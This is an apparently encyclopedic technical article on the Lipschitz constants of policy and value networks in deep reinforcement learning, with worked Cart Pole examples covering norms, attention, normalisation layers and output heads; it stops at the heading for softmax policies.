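# Lipschitz continuity of learned policies and value functions in deep reinforcement learning

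## Reinforcement learning, policy networks and the Lipschitz condition

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks estimate how good a situation is and choose the actions. Their inputs are measurements, such as joint angles, camera images or video game frames, which are rarely exact. The Lipschitz condition limits how much a small error in the input can change a network's output. A function satisfies the condition if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The smallest such multiple is the function's Lipschitz constant, L.

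The size of L matters in practice. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, attribute the rapid back-and-forth motion of many learned controllers to networks that react too strongly to small changes in state. Such motion wears out components on a real machine and can be unsafe.

### A small control task

*Cart Pole*, a task in Gymnasium, an open-source library of test environments, is a simple example of a reinforcement learning problem. A cart slides along a frictionless track with a pole hinged to it, and the agent tries to keep the pole upright. At each time step the agent observes four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) and pushes the cart left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for each step. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when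 the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the center, or after 500 steps.

Formally, Cart Pole is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward r(s, a), a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

The four numbers the agent observes in Cart Pole describe the state completely, so the observation and the state are the same, but in many tasks they differ. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, treats an observation in general as a noisy or partial view of a hidden state. An observation perturbation of size ε changes what the agent observes by at most ε and leaves the true state unchanged. For example, if the pole leans by 2.0 degrees and a faulty sensor reports 2.1, the agent acts on 2.1 but the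 pole keeps falling from 2.0.

The agent's aim is a large return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth 0.84. A Cart Pole episode that lasts all 500 steps has a return of about 99.3, while one that fails after 20 steps has a return of about 18.2. The return cannot exceed 1/(1−γ) = 100, however long the episode lasts.

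A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value function V<sup>π</sup>(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π. The action-value function Q<sup>π</sup>(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. Its values are called Q-values. The optimal function Q* gives the highest Q-value that any policy can achieve for each state and action. An agent that knew Q* could act optimally by following the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

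### The networks inside an agent

In a task with only a few states, the agent can keep its Q-values in a table. Cart Pole's four readings vary continuously, so no table can list every state, and a network has to generalise from the states the agent has visited to new ones. Such a network usually has a trunk, which turns the observation into a list of numbers called features, and a head, which turns the features into the output.

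In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a Q-network of this kind on seven video games. The network takes four successive screen images of 84 by 84 pixels as input. Its trunk has two convolutional layers and a layer of 256 units, and its head is a single linear layer with one output for each valid action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. One pass through the network therefore gives all the Q-values for a state. *Smoothness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Action Spaces* (Asadi, 2020) describes a second design, which takes both the state and an action as input and outputs a single Q-value. This design can handle infinitely many actions, such as every possible motor torque, but it makes the best action hard to find.

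Many agents pair two networks. The actor outputs the policy and the critic estimates the expected return, as either V or Q. *Autonomous Adaptive Solver Selection for Chemistry Integration via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a compact example, an agent that chooses between two numerical solvers. Its trunk φ has two layers of 128 units, and its two heads are

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \text{Softmax}(W\varphi(s)), \qquad V(s) = w^\top \varphi(s).$$

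W is a matrix with one row per action, and w is a vector. The softmax exponentiates the action scores and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials to give probabilities. With the same architecture in Cart Pole, the actor would output two probabilities, for left and right, and the critic would output one number. For continuous actions, the actor's head commonly outputs a Gaussian distribution over them, as in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026).

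The actor and critic may share a trunk, as in *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), or have separate trunks, as in *Designing Quantum Error Correcting Codes to fit decoders via Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If a shared trunk magnifies a small change in the observation, the magnified change reaches both heads. With separate trunks, the actor can be sensitive to a change that barely affects the critic, so measuring the sensitivity of one tells us little about the other.

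### The Lipschitz condition and its weaker relatives

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition for any two ways of measuring distance, d₁ for inputs and d₂ for outputs. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between the two, over all pairs of distinct inputs:

$$L = \sup_{x \neq x'} \frac{d_2(f(x), f(x'))}{d_1(x, x')}.$$

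The function f is Lipschitz if L is finite. Changing the observation by a distance ε then changes the output by at most Lε. For a function of one variable, L is the steepest slope of any line joining two points on the graph. A function with L at most 1 is called a non-expansion because two outputs are never further apart than their inputs.

For f(x) = 3x, every line through two points on the graph has slope 3, so L = 3. The square root has no finite L because its graph becomes vertical as x approaches zero. A step function, equal to 0 up to x = 0 and 1 beyond it, also has no finite L and is not even continuous.

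| Input moves from 0 to | 3x changes by | √x changes by | Step changes by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.001 | 1 |

In the last row the output of 3x has changed by 3 times the input change, that of the square root by 1,000 times and that of the step by a million times. But the square root still settles down as the input change shrinks, and it does so at a definite rate. It is Hölder continuous, meaning that for some constant C and some power α, greater than 0 and at most 1,

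$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le C\,|x - x'|^{\alpha}.$$

The square root satisfies the Hölder condition with C = 1 and α = 1/2, because (√x − √x′)² ≤ |√x − √x′|(√x + √x′) = |x − x′|. When α = 1, the Hölder condition is the Lipschitz condition.

On a bounded range of inputs, every Lipschitz function is Hölder continuous and every Hölder continuous function is continuous, but neither converse holds. For example, the function −1/ln x, set to 0 at x = 0, is continuous there but fails the Hölder condition for every power. In practice, the conditions differ in how much a more accurate sensor reduces the guaranteed output error. Halving that error requires halving the input error for 3x and quartering it for the square root near zero. At a step, reducing the input error doesn't help unless it reaches zero.

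*Deep Q-Learning on Hölder Spaces* (2026) studies Q-functions that are twice differentiable in the state but only Lipschitz in the action. Because of this difference in smoothness, it proposes a network that handles the two inputs separately.

### Local constants and the choice of norm

A global Lipschitz constant has to be large enough for the steepest part of a function, even if the function is much flatter elsewhere. Suppose a version of Cart Pole allowed a push of any strength between −1 and 1, and a controller set the push to tanh(20θ), where θ is the pole's angle in radians. The controller's global Lipschitz constant is 20, its slope at θ = 0. At θ = 0.2, just inside the angle at which the episode ends, the push is already nearly at full strength and the slope is about 0.03. A sensor error of 0.01 can therefore change the push by about 0.2 when the pole is upright, but by less than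 0.0005 at θ = 0.2.

The local Lipschitz constant captures this difference. It is the same ratio restricted to inputs near a given point. For a differentiable function, it is the norm of the Jacobian (the matrix of the outputs' derivatives with respect to the inputs) at that point. Kwak and Hwang argue that one global limit on a controller can rule out the best policy, since no single constant suits every region of the input space. A good balancing policy, for example, may well need to be steep only near the upright position.

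Both kinds of constant depend on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. Of the three common norms, the 1-norm adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates, the Euclidean norm takes the square root of the sum of their squares, and the maximum norm takes the largest absolute change. For example, a function that adds up Cart Pole's four readings has a constant of 4 when the maximum norm measures the input, because all four readings can change by ε at once. Its constant is 2 with the Euclidean norm and 1 with the 1-norm.

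The gap between the Euclidean and maximum norms widens with the size of the input. The Q-network of Mnih and colleagues has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 input numbers. If each one changes by ε, the Euclidean size of the change is √28,224 ε = 168ε, so an L of 1 in the Euclidean norm guarantees only that the output moves by at most 168ε. The constant also depends on the units. Rewriting a function of the pole's angle to take degrees instead of radians divides its constant by about 57. A Lipschitz constant therefore means little without its norms and units, and two published constants are comparable only if these agree.

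### Distances between action distributions

An actor often outputs a probability distribution. Defining the actor's Lipschitz constant then requires a distance between distributions, and two such distances are in general use.

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions μ and ν assign to the same event. For a finite set of actions this comes to

$$\text{TV}(\mu, \nu) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |\mu(a) - \nu(a)|.$$

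If a perturbation shifts the Cart Pole actor from 70% left and 30% right to 60% left and 40% right, the total variation distance is 0.1, the share of probability that has moved. Under this definition the distance lies between 0 and 1, but *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* notes that some authors define it as twice this amount.

Wasserstein distance also takes account of how far the probability moves. If we picture the two distributions as piles of sand, it is the least average distance over which the sand has to travel to turn one pile into the other:

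$$W(\mu, \nu) = \inf_{j} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim j}\,[d(x, y)],$$

where j ranges over all ways of pairing the sand in one pile with places in the other. If every move costs 1 whatever its length, the Wasserstein distance becomes the total variation distance, as *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems* (2024) points out. For left and right in Cart Pole there is only one move to make, so with a cost of 1 the two distances agree.

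Total variation distance and Wasserstein distance can give very different results when actions are continuous. Two Gaussian distributions over a motor command, both with standard deviation 0.01 but with means of 0 and 0.05, barely overlap, so their total variation distance is about 0.99. Their Wasserstein distance is 0.05, the difference between their means. Narrowing both distributions equally brings the total variation distance closer to 1 but leaves the Wasserstein distance unchanged. Asadi and colleagues use a similar case to argue for Wasserstein distance when measuring how well a learned model predicts the next state. If the predicted and true distributions do not overlap at all, the total variation distance is 1 however close the predictions are to the true outcomes.

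A deterministic continuous-control policy whose action changes smoothly with the observation is Lipschitz in Wasserstein distance but not in total variation distance, which jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the action changes at all. The right distance to use depends on how the reward varies with the action. If the reward changes gradually, a small Wasserstein distance guarantees a small change in expected reward. If the reward changes abruptly, as when a gripper drops a glass below a certain force, two nearby actions can have very different results, and only a small total variation distance gives that guarantee.

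### Three functions and two kinds of change

The sentence "the Q-function is Lipschitz" is ambiguous, because three different functions are in play.

The learned network is an explicit formula whose Lipschitz constant depends only on its weights and architecture. Anyone who has these can bound the constant without knowing anything about the environment.

Another is the true value function, the expected return in the environment. Debes and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments*, note that it is unknown in practice and that a trained critic is used in its place. The true function's smoothness depends on the reward, the transitions and the policy, as a proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) makes explicit, and not on the critic. A critic that outputs 50 for every state of Cart Pole has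 a Lipschitz constant of 0, regardless of how sharply the true value changes with the pole's angle.

In the agent of Mnih and colleagues, the network outputs Q-values, and a separate step of the algorithm picks the action with the largest one. That step is not Lipschitz even when the network is, since a tiny change in two nearly equal Q-values can switch the chosen action from left to right.

Papers on reinforcement learning also use the word "Lipschitz" for both sensitivity to inputs and sensitivity to weights. These can differ greatly. In f(x) = wx, with weight w = 3 and input x = 100, a change of 0.1 in the input moves the output by 0.3, while a change of 0.1 in the weight moves it by 10. *Variance Reduction Based Experience Replay for Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that Q<sup>π</sup> is Lipschitz in the weights of the policy. The proof compares two policies at the same state and action,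 and the bound grows with 1/(1−γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99. *Markov Decision Processes of the Third Kind* (2026) bounds the effect of changing weights and inputs together, with a constant that involves limits on the size of both.

Sensitivity to the weights matters during training, when every update changes them. After training, the weights are fixed, so a faulty sensor changes only the input x, and the Lipschitz constant with respect to x bounds the resulting change in the network's output.

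## Why a feed-forward network is Lipschitz, and what makes its constant large

A feed-forward network alternates linear layers with activation functions. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b, and the activation function then applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately. Each of these steps has its own Lipschitz constant, and the product of these constants is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. All constants in this section use the Euclidean norm for both inputs and outputs.

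### From one layer to a whole network

For two inputs x and x′ to a linear layer, the bias cancels:

$$\|(Wx + b) - (Wx' + b)\| = \|W(x - x')\| \le \|W\|_2\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Here ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. The two sides are equal when x − x′ points in the direction that W stretches most, so the spectral norm is exactly the layer's Lipschitz constant. For example, diag(2, 1), which doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, has a spectral norm of 2. A convolution is also a linear operation, so the same result applies to the convolutional layers of an Atari agent.

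The spectral norm depends on the pattern of the weights as well as their size. A 64 by 64 matrix with every entry equal to 0.1 has a spectral norm of 6.4, because it multiplies the vector of all ones by 6.4. If the same entries are given random signs, the spectral norm is only about 1.6.

An activation function acts on one coordinate at a time, so its Lipschitz constant is its steepest slope. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) derives the constants of common activation functions.

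| Activation | Formula | Lipschitz constant | Steepest at |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 1 | any x above 0 |
| tanh | tanh(x) | 1 | x = 0 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) | 1/4 | x = 0 |
| GELU | x times the normal cumulative probability at x | about 1.13 | x ≈ 1.4 |
| Swish (or SiLU) | x times sigmoid(x) | about 1.1 | x ≈ 2.4 |

Some earlier papers gave the sigmoid a Lipschitz constant of 1, which is a valid upper bound but four times too large at every layer. Softmax, whose outputs each depend on all of its inputs, has a constant of 1/2, as *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) also finds.

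Suppose that f has constant L<sub>f</sub> and that g, applied to the output of f, has constant L<sub>g</sub>. Then

$$\|g(f(x)) - g(f(x'))\| \le L_g\,\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L_g L_f\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Repeating this argument through a critic with weight matrices W₁ to W<sub>n</sub>, activations with constant L<sub>σ</sub> and a linear head w gives

$$L \le \|w\|_2 \prod_{i=1}^{n} L_\sigma \|W_i\|_2.$$

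Debes and Tuytelaars use this argument to justify treating their critic and policy as Lipschitz. Their policy ends in one more weight matrix and a final activation such as tanh, each of which contributes a factor. Their formula for the policy omits the spectral norm of that last matrix, which belongs in the product because doubling the matrix can double the change in the output.

Many deeper networks use residual blocks, which add the input back to the output of an inner branch φ, giving x + φ(x). By the triangle inequality, the change in a sum is at most the sum of the changes, so the block's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 + L<sub>φ</sub>, where L<sub>φ</sub> is the constant of φ. Ten blocks in sequence, each with an inner constant of 0.5, therefore have a combined constant of at most 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58. With an inner constant of 1, the bound is 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. The true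 constant can be much smaller, because the inner branch may cancel part of the input. If φ(x) = −0.5x, the block outputs 0.5x and its constant is 0.5, but the bound is 1.5.

Luo and colleagues extend the rule to any network without loops. They multiply the constants along each route from input to output and add up the products. A stack of ten residual blocks has 1,024 routes, because the signal can pass through or skip each block's inner branch.

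### Why the product bound is loose

Consider a network with two inputs and one output:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x), \qquad W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = (0,\ 3).$$

The spectral norms are 2 and 3 and the ReLU's constant is 1, so the product bound is 6. But W₂ gives zero weight to the first coordinate, the only one that W₁ doubles, so f(x) = 3 max(0, x₂), whose true constant is 3.

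If W₂ is (3, 0) instead, the function becomes 3 max(0, 2x₁) and its constant is 6. The two networks have the same spectral norms, so no upper bound computed from these norms alone can be below 6 for either. The product bound assumes that each layer's most-stretched output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

Activations are a second reason the product of spectral norms can exceed the true Lipschitz constant. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its two weight matrices each have a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound is 2. The true constant is 1, because the two units are never active at the same time.

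The slack in the product bound compounds with depth. The survey by Luo and colleagues includes an estimate that, for very wide layers whose directions of greatest stretch are random and independent, the true constant is roughly the product bound divided by π once for each layer after the first. The bound would then be about 31 times too large for four layers and about 30,000 times too large for ten. Training does not leave the layers independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

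Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured how loose the product bound is for trained classifiers. In a problem with only two inputs, they could compute the local Lipschitz constant at a million points, and the largest value was 144.2. The largest value at the training points alone was 135.8, and the product bound was 389.1. The function was steepest along the boundaries between classes, which ran close to the training points.

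For ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet photographs, the product bound was about 40 orders of magnitude above the largest local constant Khromov and Singh found. Even before training, it was around 10<sup>27</sup>. The largest local constant at sampled inputs can only underestimate the true constant, since the network may be steeper elsewhere. They therefore searched for steeper points in a smaller network, ResNet18, by blending the images with the highest local constants. Local constants at the blends were higher on the whole, but by less than a factor of two. Blends of real images still resemble real images, so this is weak evidence about inputs unlike anything in the data.

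### Finite does not mean small

A network with four weight matrices of spectral norm 10 and ReLU activations between them has a product bound of 10⁴ = 10,000. The bound is exact if each layer has a single unit with weight 10 and no bias, because the output for any positive input x is then 10,000x. In that network, an error of 0.001 in a positive input changes the output by 10.

A Lipschitz bound of 10,000 is nearly useless in Cart Pole, where all returns lie between 0 and 100, because it allows an observation perturbation of 0.01 to move the predicted value across the whole range. A critic with sensible outputs could not be this steep everywhere, but it could be in a narrow region, and the bound does not identify that region.

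The bound also depends on the activation. Replacing the ReLUs between the four layers with sigmoids lowers it to 10,000/4³, or about 156, while using GELUs raises it to about 14,400.

Depth can make the bound large before training starts. Luo's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, works out the bound for random initial weights. A large random matrix with m rows and n columns, whose entries have standard deviation s, has a spectral norm of about (√m + √n)s. The common Kaiming initialisation sets s = √(2/n), so a square layer starts with a spectral norm of about 2√2 ≈ 2.8, whatever its width. Four square layers give a starting bound of about 64, and ten give about 33,000.

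A network sometimes needs a large Lipschitz constant to be accurate. Suppose that in some version of Cart Pole, the return is 99.3 from a state where the pole can still be saved and 18.2 from a state 0.1 radians away where it can't. A critic that predicts both returns correctly must have a constant of at least (99.3 − 18.2)/0.1 = 811 per radian. Multiplying every reward by 10 would raise this minimum to 8,110 without making the task any harder.

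### The conditions behind "typically"

The layer-by-layer argument requires finite weights and Lipschitz activations. Debes and Tuytelaars consider both conditions mild. In their experiments, they saw no exploding Q-values or erratic actions, which would have occurred if the weights had diverged to infinity.

The condition on activations excludes a few simple functions, such as squaring. The slope of x² is 2x, which grows without limit, so a network with a squaring activation has no global Lipschitz constant. The constant of x² is 2 on inputs between −1 and 1 and 20 on inputs between −10 and 10. The same problem arises wherever a network multiplies two quantities that both depend on its input.

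Layers like these are Lipschitz only if their inputs stay within a fixed range. Atari screens meet this requirement because pixel brightness is bounded. Cart Pole meets it only in part, because its termination rules limit the position and the angle but not the two velocities. A faulty sensor could also produce readings far outside its normal range.

An ordinary network of linear layers and ReLUs has a Lipschitz constant with respect to the observation that holds for inputs of any size. Bounded inputs matter only for the network's sensitivity to its weights.

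### From the features to the observation

A linear critic head, V = w<sup>⊤</sup>φ, is Lipschitz in the features φ, with constant ‖w‖. This alone does not make the agent Lipschitz in its observations, because the layers before the head transform the observation into φ.

Suppose that ‖w‖ = 2 and that the trunk can magnify a change in its input by a factor of up to 50. The critic's constant with respect to the trunk's input is then at most 100. Many agents also standardise each sensor reading first, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If a reading barely varied during training, with a standard deviation of 0.01, this step multiplies any error by 100. The bound with respect to the raw reading is therefore 10,000, even though the head's constant is still 2.

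Stacking observations has a milder effect. If each of the Atari agent's four screen images contains an error of Euclidean size ε, the stack contains an error of size √(4ε²) = 2ε. An error in a single image also remains in four successive inputs.

A smooth head does not make the network continuous if an earlier step is discontinuous. A tiny change in the observation can then move the features by a fixed amount and the output by up to ‖w‖ times that amount.

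### Attention

Attention is the main operation in transformers, which some agents use to process a history of observations or a list of objects. Its input is a sequence of vectors called tokens. For each token, the layer computes a score against every token, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens. In dot-product attention, the score is the dot product of the two tokens after each passes through a linear layer.

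Both factors of the score in dot-product attention depend on the input, so the score's slope is unbounded, as it is for the squaring activation. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

A small example shows why. Take three tokens that are single numbers, x, c and −c, and leave out the linear layers. The scores for the first token are x², xc and −xc, so its output is

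$$\frac{x e^{x^2} + c\,e^{xc} - c\,e^{-xc}}{e^{x^2} + e^{xc} + e^{-xc}}.$$

At x = 0 all three weights are 1/3 and the output is 0. The output's slope with respect to x there is (1 + 2c²)/3, which is 1 for c = 1, 67 for c = 10, and 6,667 for c = 100. A small increase in x shifts weight from −c to c, and the further apart these two tokens are, the more the average moves.

Dot-product attention is still locally Lipschitz, with a finite constant on any bounded set of inputs. In their survey, Luo and colleagues quote an upper bound on this constant for sequences of n tokens whose combined Euclidean norm is at most δ. For large δ, the bound grows in proportion to δ²√n. The δ² factor matches the example, where multiplying c by ten multiplies the slope by roughly a hundred.

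### Normalisation layers

Layer normalisation rescales a list of features so that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}} + b.$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the features in x, γ (not the discount factor) and b are learned, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With γ = 1 and b = 0, the output of a layer with 64 features has Euclidean norm at most √64 = 8. Putting layer normalisation before an attention layer therefore keeps the attention layer's input within a fixed range, so the two layers together have a finite Lipschitz constant.

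Layer normalisation can itself be very steep. If all the features in x are equal, σ = 0 and the layer divides by √c alone. The Jacobian in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* gives a slope of γ/√c at such a point, which is about 316 for γ = 1 and c = 0.00001.

With two features, layer normalisation maps the input (1, 1) to (0, 0). The input (1.001, 0.999) has a variance of 0.000001 and maps to about (0.30, −0.30), so each output coordinate changes by roughly 300 times as much as the matching input coordinate. At (2, 0) the output is already very close to (1, −1), and moving the two features a further 0.001 apart has almost no effect. The output therefore depends mostly on which feature is larger. The effect is less extreme with more features, but small errors still grow most when the features are nearly equal. This happens, for example, when all the ReLU units in a layer are inactive,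 since every output is 0.

Root-mean-square normalisation (RMSNorm) is a variant that does not subtract the mean, so it is steepest near an input of zero. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) shows that its Lipschitz constant is at most 2γ/√c. If the input's Euclidean norm never falls below r, the constant is at most 2γ√N/r for N features. With 64 features, γ = 1 and r = 8, that limit is 2. The usual worst case of several hundred matters only if the agent reaches inputs near zero.

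After training, batch normalisation normally uses a stored mean and variance for each feature, so it only shifts and scales, and its slope does not depend on the current input. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) derives this slope as 1/√(σ² + c) for a feature with stored variance σ², before any learned scaling. The slope is gentle for a feature that varied a lot in training, but about 95 for one with a stored variance of 0.0001.

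### Hard choices inside a network

Networks that choose between alternatives are generally not Lipschitz. In a mixture of experts with top-k routing, a small router network scores several subnetworks, called experts, and only the k with the highest scores process the input. Suppose that k = 1 and that two experts tie for the highest score at some input, where their outputs are 20 and 50. An arbitrarily small change in the observation can then switch which expert is used, and the output jumps by about 30. The jump is absent only if the experts agree where the router switches, which the architecture does not ensure.

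Quantised codes have the same weakness. A quantiser replaces a list of features with the nearest entry in a fixed list, the codebook. With the codes 0 and 1, a feature of 0.4999 becomes 0 and a feature of 0.5001 becomes 1, so the quantiser behaves like the step function described earlier. The jump is limited, however. If the rest of the network has a constant of 3, the output jumps by at most 3 times the distance between the codes.

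The jumps in a quantiser's output are easy to miss when checking a network's derivatives. The output is constant between switching points, so its derivative is 0 almost everywhere and a local Lipschitz constant computed from the Jacobian is also 0. The jump appears only when you compare two inputs on opposite sides of a switching point.

### How the constant changes during training

Most of the evidence on how training changes the constant comes from classifiers. Khromov and Singh trained a ReLU network with layers of 256 units to classify short one-dimensional signals. The largest local constant on the training data grew to 63 times its initial value, and the product bound grew to 66 times its own. In a network with layers of 65,536 units, they grew 40-fold and 10-fold, respectively. The growth also occurred with a squared-error loss, which is closer to the loss many critics use. The local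 constants grew as well as the bound, so the functions themselves became steeper.

Luo's thesis explains part of this growth by tracking the spectral norm of each layer during stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of data. The average gradient can raise or lower a spectral norm, but the random differences between batches raise it on average. For example, the spectral norm of diag(1, 1) is 1. Adding a small number d to one diagonal entry and subtracting it from the other raises it to 1 + |d|, whether d is positive or negative.

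Luo trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, for 344,370 steps, and the product bound was still rising at the end, with no sign of levelling off. In some runs, it both rose and fell during the first 50 steps. In a test with handwritten digits, replacing more of the labels with random ones made the product bound smaller. The analysis assumes that the noise in different layers is unrelated and Gaussian, and Luo warns that the Gaussian assumption may fail for small batches. The analysis also tracks only the product bound, so it does not show how much steeper the network itself became.

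*Guiding Two-Layer Neural Network Lipschitzness via Gradient Descent Learning Rate Constraints* (2025) proves that if the learning rate shrinks quickly enough, the Lipschitz constant of a two-layer network very probably stays below a fixed limit however long training lasts. This fits with Luo's analysis, in which noise pushes the constant up in proportion to the learning rate. But the proof covers a small network trained with plain gradient descent, while many reinforcement learning agents use deeper networks and a constant learning rate.

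The Lipschitz constant can be expected to grow in reinforcement learning too. As a Cart Pole agent improves, its returns rise from about 18 towards 99. The critic's outputs then have to spread over a wider range, so the same differences between states require steeper slopes. *Modeling quantum neural network gradient with reinforcement learning* (2026) describes rising spectral norms as a natural result of fitting increasingly complex value functions. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced SimbaV2, an agent designed to limit the growth of its weights and features, which achieved state-of-the-art results across 57 continuous control tasks. That result shows that controlling the norms can help an agent learn, but it does not measure the agent's Lipschitz constant.

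The distinction between the product bound and a network's actual sensitivity matters most in networks with normalisation layers. If layer normalisation follows a linear layer without a bias, multiplying that layer's weights by ten hardly changes the output, because the normalisation divides the factor of ten out. The product bound still becomes ten times larger. Growing weights can therefore inflate the bound while the agent's sensitivity to observations stays almost the same.

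## Output heads for values, Q-values and action distributions

In this section, δ is the Euclidean norm of the change in the features entering the head. If the trunk has a Lipschitz constant of 50, an observation perturbation of size 0.001 gives a δ of at most 0.05. The head's output then changes by at most δ times the head's own Lipschitz constant. If the head outputs a probability distribution, that constant depends on both the weights and the distance used to compare distributions.

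### Scalar values and lists of Q-values

The simplest head outputs one number, V = w<sup>⊤</sup>φ + b. It is a linear layer with a single row of weights, so its Lipschitz constant is ‖w‖₂, and a feature change of size δ moves the value by at most ‖w‖₂δ. For example, a head with 256 weights of 0.1 has a constant of 1.6, so a feature change of size 0.05 moves its value by at most 0.08.

A Q-network for discrete actions has a matrix W in place of w, with one row per action. Its constant depends on which change in the list of Q-values we care about. Suppose that a Cart Pole agent computes its two Q-values from two features:

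$$Q_{\text{left}} = 10\varphi_1 + \varphi_2, \qquad Q_{\text{right}} = 10\varphi_1 - \varphi_2.$$

A feature change of size 0.1 moves each Q-value by at most 1.005 (0.1 times the norm of its row) and the pair by at most 1.41 in the Euclidean norm (0.1 times the spectral norm of W). But the difference between the two Q-values is 2φ₂, which moves by at most 0.2. The agent's preferred action depends only on this difference, so the spectral norm of a Q-head can greatly overstate how easily that preference changes.

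Agents also need a single state value from the list, usually the largest Q-value. If no Q-value moves by more than 0.1, neither does the largest, so taking the maximum is a non-expansion in the maximum norm. Agents that earn a bonus for acting randomly use a smooth version of the maximum instead:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_a \exp(\beta\,Q(s,a)), \qquad \beta > 0.$$

Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026) prove in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* that the log-sum-exp of the Q-values, scaled by 1/β, is also a non-expansion. If every Q-value rises by at most η, each term of the sum grows by a factor of at most e<sup>βη</sup>, so the result rises by at most η. This bound holds for every β, so the state value stays Lipschitz in the Q-values even when the choice of action does not.

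For continuous actions, the critic takes the observation and the action together and ends in a scalar head, so the product bound covers both inputs at once. When the action comes from the actor, it moves whenever the observation moves. If the critic's constant is L<sub>s</sub> in the observation and L<sub>a</sub> in the action, and the actor's constant is L<sub>π</sub>, then

$$|Q(s,\pi(s)) - Q(s',\pi(s'))| \le (L_s + L_a L_\pi)\,\|s - s'\|.$$

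The controller tanh(20θ) from the introduction has a Lipschitz constant of 20 per radian. If the critic has constants of 5 per radian and 4 per unit of push, the combined constant is at most 5 + 4 × 20 = 85 per radian, and 80 of that bound comes through the actor.

Many actor-critic methods also train the actor to increase the critic's value, using the critic's gradient with respect to the action. A bound on L<sub>a</sub> limits the size of this gradient but does not ensure that it is accurate. For example, adding 0.01 sin(1000a) to a critic changes its values by at most 0.01 but its gradient by up to 10. Debes and Tuytelaars therefore train their critic to match gradients as well as values. They prove that the error in the actor's update is at most proportional to the error in the critic's gradient, with a factor of 1/(1−γ).

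### A distribution over returns

Some critics predict the distribution of the return rather than only its mean. A categorical head does this with a fixed list of possible returns z₁ to z<sub>N</sub>, such as 51 values evenly spaced from −10 to 10. It outputs a logit for each one, and a softmax turns the logits ℓ into probabilities p. The value estimate is the expected return, V = Σ p<sub>i</sub>z<sub>i</sub>.

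Raising one logit moves probability towards its return and away from all the others. The effect on the estimate is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \ell_i} = p_i\,(z_i - V).$$

If each logit changes by at most a small amount η, V changes by at most about η Σ p<sub>i</sub>|z<sub>i</sub> − V|. This sum is the average distance of the return from its mean, which never exceeds the standard deviation. Because the return lies between −10 and 10, its standard deviation is at most 10, half the width of the range. This limit holds for all values of the logits, so V changes by at most 10η even when η is large.

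A head comes close to this limit when it puts almost half of the probability on −10 and almost half on 10. Raising the logit of 10 by 0.1 and lowering that of −10 by 0.1 then moves V from 0 to about 0.997, close to the limit of 1 for a change of this size. The head is much less sensitive when it concentrates the probability on a narrow range of returns. If it splits the probability equally between 2.8 and 3.2, its local constant is 0.2.

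Each logit is a linear function of the features, so a feature change of size δ moves it by at most δ times the norm of its row of weights. If no row has a norm above 2, a feature change of size 0.05 moves each logit by at most 0.1 and the value by at most 1. The value estimate also stays between −10 and 10 however large the weights become, whereas the output of a scalar head is unbounded. A wider range of returns makes the constant larger. For example, a range of 0 to 100, which would suit Cart Pole, gives a constant of 50.

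### Softmax policies

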